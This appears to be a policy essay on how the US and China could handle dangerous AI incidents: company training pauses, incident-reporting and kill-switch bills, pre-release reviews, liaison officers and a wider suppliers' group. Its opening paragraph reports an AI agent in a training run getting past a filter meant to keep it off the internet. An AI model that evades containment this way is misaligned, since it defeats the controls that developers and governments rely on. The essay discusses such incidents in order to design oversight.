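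Developers have also shown that they can stop quickly. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. If a company can do this within five days, a president's order to stop would be technically feasible.

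Supporters can add that a bargain doesn't have to last forever. If the next two or three years are the most dangerous, an understanding that holds while Trump is in office could cover much of that time. Even the few months before an open-weight model catches up would give hospitals and power companies time to fix weaknesses the closed model had found.

This is a strong case for starting with the United States and China. But the pauses are weaker evidence than they look, because the companies decided what to stop and when to resume, and they expected to resume soon with better safeguards. A company asked to stop for years to keep a promise to a foreign government would have much more reason to resist or lobby.

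Companies also influence the governments that are supposed to control them. Caputo and Curi report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips to China is good for American security. According to Lau and colleagues, Huang resigned in November during a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. A president who depends on a company for economic growth may be slow to use his powers over it.

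### Extending the leaders' reach

Mandatory reporting would do most to fix the first weakness, and Congress is considering several versions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

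*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a bill Anthropic has drafted. Developers would report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Commerce could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 1 billion dollars in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a president who had promised Xi to halt a dangerous model could keep his promise only if a court agreed.

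The government can instead review models before anything goes wrong. Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give agencies access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other partners, but it rules out mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would make such reviews compulsory and give the NSA 30 days, or 60 if necessary, to complete them.

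Fifteen days is much too long for an incident channel. A better rule would require a short notice within hours and a full report later, as China's rules already do for damaged networks. It should also require the agency that receives the notice to tell the office running the channel. The FRONTIER Act, another bill before the House, could make matters worse. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules would.

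Liaison officers could pass information from AI companies to the government more directly. Since 1984, American telecommunications companies have worked alongside officials in a federal centre that coordinates repairs in emergencies. AI developers could likewise post engineers to the office that runs the incident channel, so that someone who knew the models could help answer a question from Beijing. The Center for American Progress suggests a looser arrangement, a regular US-China working group that includes companies and safety organisations. Either arrangement would work only if the company's representative could get facts from colleagues at night and pass them on without waiting for legal approval.

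When events move too fast for a call, officials could use responses that their leaders have approved in advance. A duty officer might have standing permission to have a developer cut a suspect model's internet access for an hour while both governments check their logs. The Chicago exchange's pause is a good model because it was brief, reversible and applied to every trader. Leaders shouldn't approve retaliation in advance. Kennedy's government had agreed beforehand to bomb any Cuban site that shot down an American plane, and he was wise not to follow that plan.

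Wider membership could deal with some of the remaining countries. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven states that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began to agree on common rules in London. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members. An AI version could begin with the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. But both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas China is the main target of today's chip controls. Beijing would also object to Taiwan joining as an equal member.

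An incident channel would be easier to extend to more countries than a limit, because a country could receive warnings without giving up any of its own projects. Australia already has reason to want such warnings. Each new member could leak information, so the first message would probably have to be short, with the technical details going only to the countries affected.
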